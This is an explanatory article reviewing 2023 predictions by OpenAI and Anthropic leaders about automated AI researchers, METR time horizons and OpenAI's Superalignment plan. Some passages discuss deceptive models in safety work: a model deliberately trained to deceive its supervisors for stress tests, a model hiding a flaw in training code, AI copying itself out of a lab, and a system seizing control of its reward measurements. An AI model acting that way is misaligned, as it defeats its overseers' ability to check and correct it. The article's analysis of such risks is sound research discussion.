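# Lab leaders' 2023 predictions of AI research assistants and automated researchers

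## What did lab leaders mean by an AI research assistant or an automated researcher?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) said in public when they thought AI would do research or engineering work on its own. OpenAI made the most specific statement. In July 2023 it set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years, by first building an automated researcher that would do most of the work. As of December 2026 that deadline is seven months away, and enough time has passed to begin checking what the leaders said. Checking is difficult largely because "assistant", "intern", "human-level" and "automated researcher" covered everything from a chatbot that helps with code to a system that replaces a research department.

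All these statements concern language models, which are neural networks that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, why such simple training can produce broader abilities. A model needs the answer to continue "two plus two equals", and it has to keep track of what each character knows to continue a story in which one character moves an object without another seeing.

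Amodei added that prediction teaches a model facts but doesn't settle what the model should value. Alignment, the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, addresses that gap. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's new alignment team with Ilya Sutskever, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that this method would not scale, because it assumes that the raters understand in detail what the system is doing. For the next step, Leike hoped to use scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone.

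### Models and agents in mid-2023

Nearly everyone who used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used it as a chatbot, typing a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do next. Amodei thought such chatbots suited a single question or a few, but lacked any broad ability to correct their own errors or complete a long task. They were only starting to prove simple theorems. When Patel asked why models that had memorised so much knowledge had not made a single discovery, Amodei agreed that they had made no big ones and said this was mainly because they were not yet skilled enough.

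Hobbyists and researchers were already trying to get longer stretches of work out of the same models by building agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A program runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back, and asks for the next step. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, did this with GPT-4. The user gave it a goal, and the model wrote a list of subtasks, worked on one, and then revised the list. It often repeated steps or drifted into side tasks. Leike nevertheless took the approach seriously. He thought that if a model did small, self-contained tasks very well, a program could combine them into something larger without any single step requiring the model to pursue a long-run goal.

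### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has since put a number on how limited the agents of 2023 were. Its researchers Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no usable human result. An agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

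p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, such as the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

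The starting time horizon for 2023 is about four minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) used an enlarged set of 228 tasks to re-estimate the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes (95% interval 1.6 to 6.9), down from 5.4. About five weeks later, METR corrected a curve-fitting fault that had slightly lowered weak models' horizons and raised strong models' horizons. After that correction, it put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models have kept improving rapidly since then.

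The time horizon grew roughly 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the same proportional increase does not always reflect the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the early growth since 2023 overstates how much the models improved.

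A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a human expert, though people also misread it as the time an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

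The figures are also imprecise. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), admitted having no idea whether a model with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a true horizon of 3.5 hours or 6.5. When METR enlarged its task set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

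For predictions about automated researchers, METR's choice of tasks matters more than its error bars. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares its human standard to a new hire or freelance contractor, who lacks a long-serving employee's background. It also reports that agents do worse as tasks get messier, and research is messy. When METR asked models in 2026 to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

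The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is very large. Naam compared data from real work inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models, and at 80% success the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios deserve little trust because Naam had to derive those estimates from a separate index of model ability, but the direction of the gap fits METR's own warnings.

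### Four rungs, and what "human-level" can mean

A time horizon in hours also leaves out who chooses the task and who checks the result, and the leaders' statements differ most on these points. A four-level scale distinguishes the statements. The names of the two middle levels come from terms OpenAI used later.

| Rung | Example task | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Read a finished paper and suggest the next experiments, or write the code for one of them | Choose each piece of work and check it |
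| Automated research intern | Reproduce a published result, find out why the method fails on longer inputs, and report back; a skilled researcher might need a few days | Set the question, direct the work and judge the report |
| Automated AI researcher | Find a better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one: plan the experiments, drop the lines that fail, write up the rest | Set the broad aim and decide what to do with the findings |
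| A system that does nearly all the research | Run a lab's research programme, including the choice of problems | Keep overall control and do the small remainder |

Leike similarly divided the work into two kinds of task. The first was the ordinary engineering of implementing an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which Leike expected the whole field to automate. The second was deciding which experiments would make progress on alignment, and Leike saw automating this as the special job of OpenAI's team.

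People already disagreed about whether automating enough small tasks would add up to automating larger parts of research. Filan objected that even a small task such as "look at the results and decide what to do next" requires understanding the big picture, which is a large part of what makes research hard. Leike replied that the model's instructions could include the broader goals, and that a person could judge whether a proposed direction looked good without waiting years for the project to end. This works only if people can recognise a good direction.

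The two highest rungs are further apart than they look. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because research output would then grow tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold. If human time is the only bottleneck and AI does a share a of the work, the same staff can produce 1/(1 − a) times as much. A share of 90% gives a factor of 10, 99% gives 100, and 99.9% gives 1,000, so most of the gain comes from the last few percent. This calculation assumes that the leftover tasks are no harder than the rest and that checking the AI's work takes no human time, and neither is likely. As METR points out, an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more human labour.

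"Human-level" is the least helpful term because it could describe at least three of these stages, as well as one not listed here. Amodei used it for a model that seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation. In the same answer, he told Patel that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research. He reasoned that a lab gains little from a system that is better than the average person at every task, and that what matters is whether it can substantially speed up the thousand or so best experts. Another speaker might use the term for an agent that completes a job of several days as a competent employee would. OpenAI's plan pointed towards replacing most of a research staff's work.

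The "roughly" in OpenAI's phrase "roughly human-level" also allows for the unevenness of models' skills, which Leike and Amodei both stressed. The models of 2023 had more factual knowledge than any person but made mistakes in arithmetic. Leike did not mind a system that was far better than people at some research tasks, provided that it was not too good at dangerous ones, such as deceiving its supervisors or copying itself out of the lab's computers. "Human-level" was therefore partly an upper limit. An automated alignment researcher in this sense has to be both able to do the research and safe to trust with it, and evidence that agents can do research addresses only the first requirement.

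The meaning of "intern" has also changed. When Amodei said in 2023 that Claude, Anthropic's model, felt "like an intern in most areas", he was describing a chatbot that answered questions one at a time. OpenAI's later automated research intern works on tasks that can take a skilled researcher days.

### Rules for checking a prediction

To judge whether a statement from 2023 came true, one has to know whether it was a goal, a forecast or a conditional statement. Leike spoke of "an ambitious goal". A person can sensibly aim at something that will probably fail, so a missed goal counts against the plan and much less against the speaker's foresight. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, and a conditional statement is what the speaker expects if something else holds. When Amodei told Patel that models would keep improving across the board, he was assuming that labs could afford to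 keep scaling up and that neither safety concerns nor regulation slowed them down. If governments had stopped large training runs in 2024, his statement would not have been tested.

Judging a prediction fairly requires fixing the capability and the date before looking at the outcome. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a good example. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra said the forecast was much too conservative. In November, as Newsroom America notes, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set, so people could disagree about how to score even a forecast this exact.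 Hardly anyone in 2023 named a measure, a date and a range together, so the capability level and date for each of their statements have to come from its own wording, not from what agents turned out to do.

The speakers also had something to gain, since bold dates help with recruiting and raising money. When Leike announced the four-year goal, he said in the same answer that OpenAI was hiring a lot of people for it, especially machine learning researchers who had not worked much on alignment. Amodei ran a young company and estimated that spending on the largest models in the field would rise about a hundredfold. These interests are a reason to discount the speakers' confident tone, but they also saw unreleased models and training results that outsiders did not, so their predictions still deserve attention.

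With hindsight, it is easy to pick quotations that make a leader look either prescient or foolish. In a nearly two-hour interview with Patel, Amodei said that progress could hit a wall tomorrow, though he thought this unlikely, but also that AI was on a metaphorical exponential and that things would happen fast. He also admitted to having been wrong about most things. An effective way to avoid selective quotation is to collect all the dated statements a leader made in the period about AI doing research or engineering, and to count the vague ones and the misses along with the hits.

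## What did OpenAI set out to build in July 2023?

On 5 July 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges. Leike confirmed to Filan that by mid-2027 the team aimed to have both built the automated researcher and used it to work out how to align systems vastly smarter than people.

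Leike and Sutskever chose superintelligence as the target, rather than AI of about human ability, because they didn't know how fast the technology would move and preferred to prepare for the harder case. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Leike described the team's job narrowly, as aligning one AI system with one set of human values, and he treated choosing those values and preventing misuse as separate problems.

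Leike and Sutskever presented the target as a goal rather than a forecast, calling it "an incredibly ambitious goal" and warning that they might fail. According to a footnote, solving the problem also meant producing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety communities that the team had solved it. Declaring success or releasing a well-behaved model would not be enough. Leike told Filan that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, and he wanted independent auditors to check the team's work. He and Sutskever hoped that the team's findings would at least help others plan if it could not reach a very high level of confidence.

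### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. Two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that this meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount that did not grow with later purchases. Readers could easily miss this. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total. If OpenAI's stock of chips had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four.

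Leike thought it fairer to compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment than with OpenAI's spending on making models more capable. He told Wiblin that the pledge was much more than a threefold increase in OpenAI's alignment spending, and he told Filan that it might exceed all other investments in alignment combined. A much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep training frontier models. He also expected the team could get more compute if it found a good use for it.

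The team had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. He expected it to grow mainly through AI, in the form of millions of "virtual" staff, so it needed chips much more than office space.

### Training, validation and stress tests

OpenAI needed a reason to trust an automated researcher before giving it research to do. Leike and Sutskever therefore planned to develop a training method that would still work on tasks people struggle to judge, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process.

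The simplest idea for training was to give the human rater a second model as a critic. One model writes a program, the critic points to a possible bug, and the person checks whether the bug is real, which is much easier than finding it alone. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, such critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in text summaries.

A critic might still leave out flaws that the model can detect. To measure this, OpenAI's researchers planted flaws in some answers and trained a copy of the model to tell the flawed versions from the originals. They compared how often this copy picked out the flawed version with how often the critic named the flaw. A large difference would mean people were missing information the model had.

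Even with good critics, people can't check everything, so the team also wanted to know how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervises. Leike described an experiment that imitates this problem. Researchers label the questions a small model answers correctly as easy and the rest as hard. They then train a large model only on the easy questions and test it on the hard ones.

Leike wanted to validate alignment with methods the team had kept out of training, because a model trained on a test can pass it without being aligned. One candidate was automated interpretability, which uses AI to work out what the internal parts of a model do. OpenAI had already asked GPT-4 to explain each of the roughly 300,000 neurons (small computing units) in GPT-2, a much older model. It then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict when the neuron would be active. Most of the explanations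 were poor, though one correctly identified a neuron that responded to mentions of Canada. Leike saw this as a glimpse of automated alignment research, because no lab would have hired people to examine 300,000 neurons by hand.

For the stress tests, the team would deliberately train a model to deceive its supervisors and check whether the other methods caught it. The model's secret aim would be harmless, such as running a computer command that does nothing, because a model that had really learned to escape from the lab would be the danger the team was trying to prevent. Such a test shows how well the methods catch the kinds of deception that researchers thought to plant, but it is weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has imagined.

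### The 2022 forerunners

The plan was more than a year old by then. In a March 2022 essay, Leike had proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. That August, he and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They thought a method that could align AI of any ability would probably be very difficult to find, so they proposed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. It would need human-level skill only in the relevant fields, which they expected would make it easier to align than a general-purpose system.

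The August post set no deadline, because OpenAI did not know when models would be capable enough to contribute. The post acknowledged that an AI assistant might amplify its own subtle errors when it helped people judge other AI. It also acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. Critics made much the same objection a year later.

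In December 2022 Leike defended the approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that an automated alignment researcher would be easier to make safe than, for example, an AI that ran a company, because it could work without an internet connection or lasting memory and wouldn't have to run arbitrary code. It also wouldn't compete with other products, so OpenAI could accept a slower or more expensive system in return for safety. He thought people should still mistrust its output and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. The July 2023 announcement kept this reasoning and added a deadline, a budget and the involvement of the company's chief scientist.

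### The dates and the condition attached to them

The announcement set a four-year deadline but no interim ones. When Filan asked where the team needed to be after two years, Leike worked backwards from mid-2027. He wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly done by about mid-2026, "assuming the capabilities are there". By about mid-2025, he wanted the team to know which techniques could align such a system and to have broken the problem down until nearly all the remaining work was engineering. This schedule left roughly one year for the automated researcher to help work out how to align superintelligence.

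Leike's team left the condition about capabilities to others. He told Wiblin that someone, inside OpenAI or elsewhere, would build an excellent machine learning researcher anyway, and that his team's job was to make it trustworthy enough for alignment research. Wiblin thought many people had read the announcement as a plan to train such a system. No model in 2023 was close to that capable. The team had tried to get help from GPT-4, including by training it further on alignment material, but it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. Leike said that if GPT-5 also fell short, the team would turn to GPT-6.

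He described the four-year timeline as a compromise between urgency and what the team could plausibly achieve, and he was ready to revise it. If AI progressed slowly, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further off. If superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan.

This flexibility makes the goal hard to judge. A missed deadline would count clearly against the plan only if a model capable of doing alignment research existed by 2027 and nobody could tell whether to trust it. When Filan asked about almost this case, Leike answered that the team was accountable for its goal and would have to tell the public that it had failed, then look for more time or a different approach. He told Wiblin that the leading labs would then need to get together, put more resources into alignment and perhaps slow their capabilities work. The announcement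 did not commit OpenAI to any of this, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that the safety talk was empty without a binding promise to stop.

### How much research could it add?

Leike split research into two parts, engineering the experiments and choosing which ones to run. Experts disagreed widely about which directions in alignment were promising, so choosing better projects could be worth more than working faster on existing ones. In his December essay, he guessed that better priorities alone could make the team much more effective, even if it automated none of the engineering. But he also wrote that setting those priorities was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt.

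His hope of a tenfold, hundredfold or thousandfold increase in research rests on the formula 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of the work that AI does. The formula leaves out the time people need to judge the results. Suppose that checking a piece of AI work takes a fraction c of the time a person would have needed to do it. Research that used to cost people one hour now costs them (1 − a) + a × c hours, so the same staff can produce this many times as much:

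1 / ((1 − a) + a × c)

Figures in Leike's essay suggest that c is about 1.2%. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total.

| Share of the work done by AI | No checking | Checking takes 1.2% of the time | Checking takes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 9 times | 5 times |
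| 99% | 100 times | 46 times | 9 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 77 times | 10 times |

If checking takes up 1.2% of the work, output can never exceed about 83 times the old level, even if AI does everything else. At 10% the limit is 10 times, and automating the last few percent of the other work hardly matters. The conference figure also understates the checking Leike's team would need to do, because reviewers usually assume that authors are honest, while the team would have to consider that the author might be trying to mislead them. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that some human researchers have got away with fake results for decades.

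Scalable oversight is meant to let AI take over some of the checking. People still have work to do, because they have to decide how far to trust the AI that checks.

Compute also limits how much automation can speed up research. A model can write a thousand times as many plans for experiments, but the experiments still need chips, and the automated researchers use some of those chips. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of which go on training runs. Even if automation cut the other six weeks to nothing, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Leike made a similar argument in his interview with Filan when he raised the worry that an automated researcher could soon improve its own abilities. Large training runs take a few months, he said, so the lab would have some time to use the system before a much stronger one existed. Any alignment research that needs a new large model would have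 to wait just as long.

Leike wanted such a large pledge of computing power because he hoped to "turn compute into alignment." If his team had succeeded in automating alignment research, its progress would have been limited by the supply of chips rather than the number of researchers.

### What would be left to solve?

Filan doubted that the plan would save much work. An automated alignment researcher would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if the team could already trust it.

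Leike thought the hardest alignment problems would be left to the automated researcher. OpenAI's team only had to align a system about as capable as its own researchers, for a limited range of research tasks. A superintelligence would think much faster, work in many copies and do every kind of task, and people would want far more certainty about it than a set of tests can give. He hoped a solution for superintelligence might include mathematical guarantees, but he didn't think anyone knew what it would look like. The automated researcher would start by working out how to align a slightly better version of itself, and that version would do the same for the next.

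In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) praised the pledge and the announcement's candour but thought that this chain made the hard parts of the problem harder. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher would be a general intelligence and could just as easily make AI more capable, so the plan began by building the thing it was meant to guard against. He added that OpenAI might overshoot human level without noticing, and that if each system aligned the next, mistakes would build up because the weaker party would be supervising the stronger one at every stage. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, summed up the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment".

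Leike replied in the comments under Mowshowitz's post, comparing the plan to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers write a minimal compiler and use it to build the next one, rather than writing a modern compiler directly in machine code. As for the game of telephone, he argued that an automated researcher passes on an idea, not its own character. If it proposes a better training method, people can examine the method and use it to train the next model themselves. He also thought models were moving through the range of human ability fairly slowly. GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others on many tasks, and he expected a period in which models were useful for alignment research and still manageable.

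The compiler comparison is helpful but leaves out the main difficulty. A programmer can check a new compiler by running it on test programs, but nobody had a comparable test of whether an alignment method would work on a system smarter than its testers. Leike's answer about the game of telephone is sound only if people can spot a bad method, including one that a misaligned model has designed to look good.

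Leike was less convincing on the objection that the same tools would speed up capabilities research. His main reply was that automated machine learning research would come anyway, which Mowshowitz considered a reason for pessimism. Leike had also told Filan that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, because so few people worked on alignment. That advantage shrinks once research depends mainly on chips, since OpenAI had promised alignment only a fifth of the chips it had secured by 2023.

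### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Leike's answers to his critics mostly relied on a claim from the August 2022 post that people can evaluate alignment research much more easily than they can produce it. Among his many comparisons, he noted that a buyer can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one, and that many mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify. His best evidence from research was a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. They agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper, and on accepting 94% of the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a special mention.

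Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from the 77%, since it implied that at least one decision in eight was wrong. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree about 62% of the time. Reviewers clearly do better than chance, but they are far from reliable. Mowshowitz added that most of the 1,000 hours go on routine labour, so they don't show how hard it was to have the idea. Similarly, painting a house takes 20 hours and judging its colour takes 20 seconds, but little of the 20 hours goes into choosing the colour.

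His most serious point was that checking may be easy 99% of the time, but a deceptive system would do its damage in the other 1%. Leike's own essay supports this with the example of a malicious model that hides a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers. A human reviewer who has never heard of the trick would miss the flaw. Leike also wrote that people who are too suspicious of a program to run it may find it easier to rewrite it than to find what is wrong with it.

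Leike had a good argument against leaving alignment to human researchers to avoid relying on human judgment of AI work: if people cannot recognise a good solution, aAperson who found one could not convince anyone else. This shows that every approach needs reliable judgment, but not that people have enough of it to supervise an AI. A research field can tolerate weak reviewing when most of its members are honest, and OpenAI could not assume that its models would be. Leike acknowledged this difficulty when he told Wiblin that he worried more about measuring how aligned a system was than about making it more aligned.

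Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had developed training from human feedback with Leike and Amodei, took a position between the two sides. He agreed with many of Leike's main points and found it very plausible that AI could do huge amounts of research for labs before there was a serious risk of it taking over. He was more worried about how labs would grade the work. If they rewarded an AI for good results, a capable enough system could get the highest reward by seizing control of the measurements. Labs could instead judge each proposed action before the AI carried it out, but then they would have to reject good ideas they didn't understand.

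Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of a deadline. He argued that engineers never "solved" turbojet safety but kept refining the engines, and he expected the same of AI. Ajeya Cotra agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all, but warned that AI might progress too fast for people to take it step by step.

Leike told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from his estimate of about 60% a year earlier. That figure did not apply to the team's four-year deadline. A play-money prediction market gave the team about a 15% chance of succeeding within four years, which Leike noted could be a much harder question. Mowshowitz bet against the team in such a market, partly as a compliment, because the market would settle on the team's own verdict and he trusted the team not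 to fool itself into announcing a success.

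## What did Anthropic's leaders predict in 2023?

Anthropic's leaders made forecasts, mostly while arguing for safety work and regulation, but the company set itself no deadline like OpenAI's. In the best known of these forecasts, Dario Amodei told Patel in early August 2023 that a model which seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour or so of conversation "could happen in two or three years", or between the summers of 2025 and 2026. He gave no date for AI taking over most AI research.

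### One answer, several thresholds

Patel had asked when there would be "something kind of human level". Amodei said this depended on the threshold, and he gave a date only for the conversational one. He said a model that passed it might still not pose an existential danger, take over most AI research, or seriously change how the economy works. He thought these could come at various later times, but what would happen after the conversational threshold was unclear to him.

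The short version, "human-level AI in two or three years", combines the label from Patel's question with the date from the start of Amodei's answer. It omits the rest of the answer, so it reads as a forecast that AI would be able to do researchers' jobs by 2026. Patel noticed the distinction and next asked why a model that could pass for an educated person would not also replace people in the economy.

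Another of Amodei's forecasts was repeated without its qualifications even sooner. On 25 July, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee, partly about AI and biological weapons. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he warned of a substantial risk that in two to three years AI could fill in all the steps an attacker was missing, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal opened by remarking that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years, and that it might be shorter. His remark left out the upper estimate of three years and the condition about safeguards.

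Amodei's statements to the Senate and to Patel, about a week apart, covered several different thresholds:

| Threshold | Date Amodei gave |
|---|---|
| AI seems like a generally well-educated person for an hour | Could happen in two or three years |
| AI can supply the missing steps of a biological attack | Substantial risk in two to three years; "could be 50-50" |
| AI is autonomous enough to cause serious alignment problems | Probably not within two years, but perhaps soon after |
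| AI takes over most AI research | No date; possibly later than the conversational threshold |
| AI contributes most to scientific progress | "At some point" |

He did hint at when AI might take over research. A few minutes before the well-known answer, he listed "AI taking over research from humans" among several thresholds and said he suspected they would all come within a few years. He could have meant within a few years of 2023 or of one another. If "a few" means three to five, the first reading gives 2026 to 2028. The second allows research automation to follow the conversational threshold as late as 2031.

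Passing the conversational threshold is weak evidence of research ability. During an hour's conversation, a person reads every reply and steers the next one, so the model never has to work alone for long. GPT-4 could keep up a long conversation in 2023, though METR later estimated its time horizon at about four minutes. Amodei also didn't specify who would talk to the model or how hard they would try to make it fail, so people can disagree about when a model first passed.

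### From intern to main contributor

Patel asked what salary Claude would be worth as an employee at Anthropic, and whether it was meaningfully speeding up AI progress. Amodei compared it to an intern in most areas and a savant in a few, where it might be better than anyone at the company. He named no salary and didn't say whether Claude was speeding up AI progress.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) said models that write code were already making AI researchers more productive. Anthropic also needed less human feedback because of Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI judges answers against a list of written principles. The company saw these as the start of a feedback loop that could make very capable AI arrive especially quickly. In both cases, people still chose the work and checked it.

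Patel then raised a detailed model of an "intelligence explosion" by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Amodei thought the basic order of events was likely, with AI systems first making people more productive, then equaling their productivity, and finally becoming the main contributor to scientific progress. He gave no dates for these steps and suspected that all the detailed models were right about one thing and wrong about ten others.

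Amodei was also much vaguer than OpenAI about AI doing alignment research. A month after Leike and Sutskever built a four-year plan around the idea, he told Patel that intelligence was useful for judging other intelligence and "maybe someday even for doing the alignment research itself". He compared alignment to juggling, where a person who can manage three balls must practise a great deal before managing five, and didn't think of it as a single problem that somebody would one day solve. His aims for the next two to three years were far more modest than OpenAI's and much easier to meet. He hoped that developers would be better at telling good models from bad ones and would have more ways to make good behaviour likely.

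### What could hold automation back

Amodei told Patel that a model that could pass for an educated person might not take over AI research or much other work, partly because a merely above-average system might do little to speed up the best experts. He called this comparative advantage, but economists use that term to mean that even workers who are worse at everything can be worth employing for the tasks where they are least behind. By that logic, a mediocre model could still speed up research by doing the experts' routine coding, even if Amodei was right that it might not take over the research.

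His other reason was the friction of adopting chatbots. Companies that bought them struggled to fit them into how they already worked, and many used them far less efficiently than they could have. This friction should delay a customer service department more than an AI lab, where the staff build the models, try them first and can change their own tools.

Amodei thought a deliberate slowdown for safety was the main thing that could prevent even the conversational model from arriving on time. He had told the senators that rigorous safety tests could slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. In September Anthropic (2023) promised, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Amodei's forecast therefore depended partly on his own company's decisions.

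He thought a technical barrier was much less likely. He didn't expect a shortage of data or computing power to stop progress, and he would have been very surprised if models had simply stopped improving with scale. But he had an explanation ready in case they did, and it concerned programming in particular. A language model learns by reducing its average error over all N words in its training text (strictly, over tokens, which are words or parts of words):

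L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Every word counts equally, although a few may decide whether a program works. Suppose one word in 1,000 is decisive, and a better model raises its probability from 10% to 90%. The error on that word falls by log 9, or about 2.2, but the average error falls by only about 0.002. Training might therefore focus on common patterns and neglect the rare choices that matter most to an expert programmer.

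In that case, Amodei said, developers would have to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results they want. This would slow them down because they would have to design the rewards, whereas next-word prediction needs only text. He expected models to need some reinforcement learning for long tasks anyway, but he didn't expect it to take much extra computing power.

### A predictable trend, unpredictable skills

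Amodei based his dates on the growth of computing power. In his testimony he estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as effective every year. Together these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 180 and 8,000 times over three years, which is a very wide range for the part of the forecast that Amodei called predictable.

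He concluded from this trend that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across many fields of science and engineering. This is the closest he came in 2023 to dating AI's role in research, and "facilitate" suggests that people would still be in charge. He treated autonomy separately, as a long-term matter, and didn't say how many years away it was. He told the senators that most AI systems only conversed with their users, and that they would become harder to control as they gained the ability to act in the world.

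Growth in computing power doesn't show when a particular skill will arrive. Amodei told Patel that a model's average error was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that the arrival of a specific ability was as hard to predict as the weather on a particular day. In November, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he repeated that the general trend was predictable but the timing of specific skills was very hard to predict. He said dangerous skills would arrive "at some unknown point in the near future".

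Amodei could give a date for biological weapons because he had evidence about that skill in particular. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the whole process of an attack, and found that current models could sometimes supply steps that an attacker couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. Older models did worse. Amodei had seen similar trends in other skills. When models learned arithmetic, for example, their chance of giving the right answer could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before anyone saw them get a sum right. He cited no comparable study of AI research in his testimony, and without one he had little basis for predicting when models would take it over.

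### Research automation in Anthropic's policies

In March, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that most or all knowledge work might be automatable in the "not-too-distant future", a broad claim that includes AI research. Anthropic thought this general picture was more likely right than wrong, but left open whether future systems would act independently or only produce information for people.

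In a footnote, Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a 250-fold increase in training computation, and guessed that another 50-fold increase separated GPT-3 from the best models of 2023. It expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years. Many of its staff felt that a jump that large could produce human-level performance on most tasks, and they concluded that there was a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

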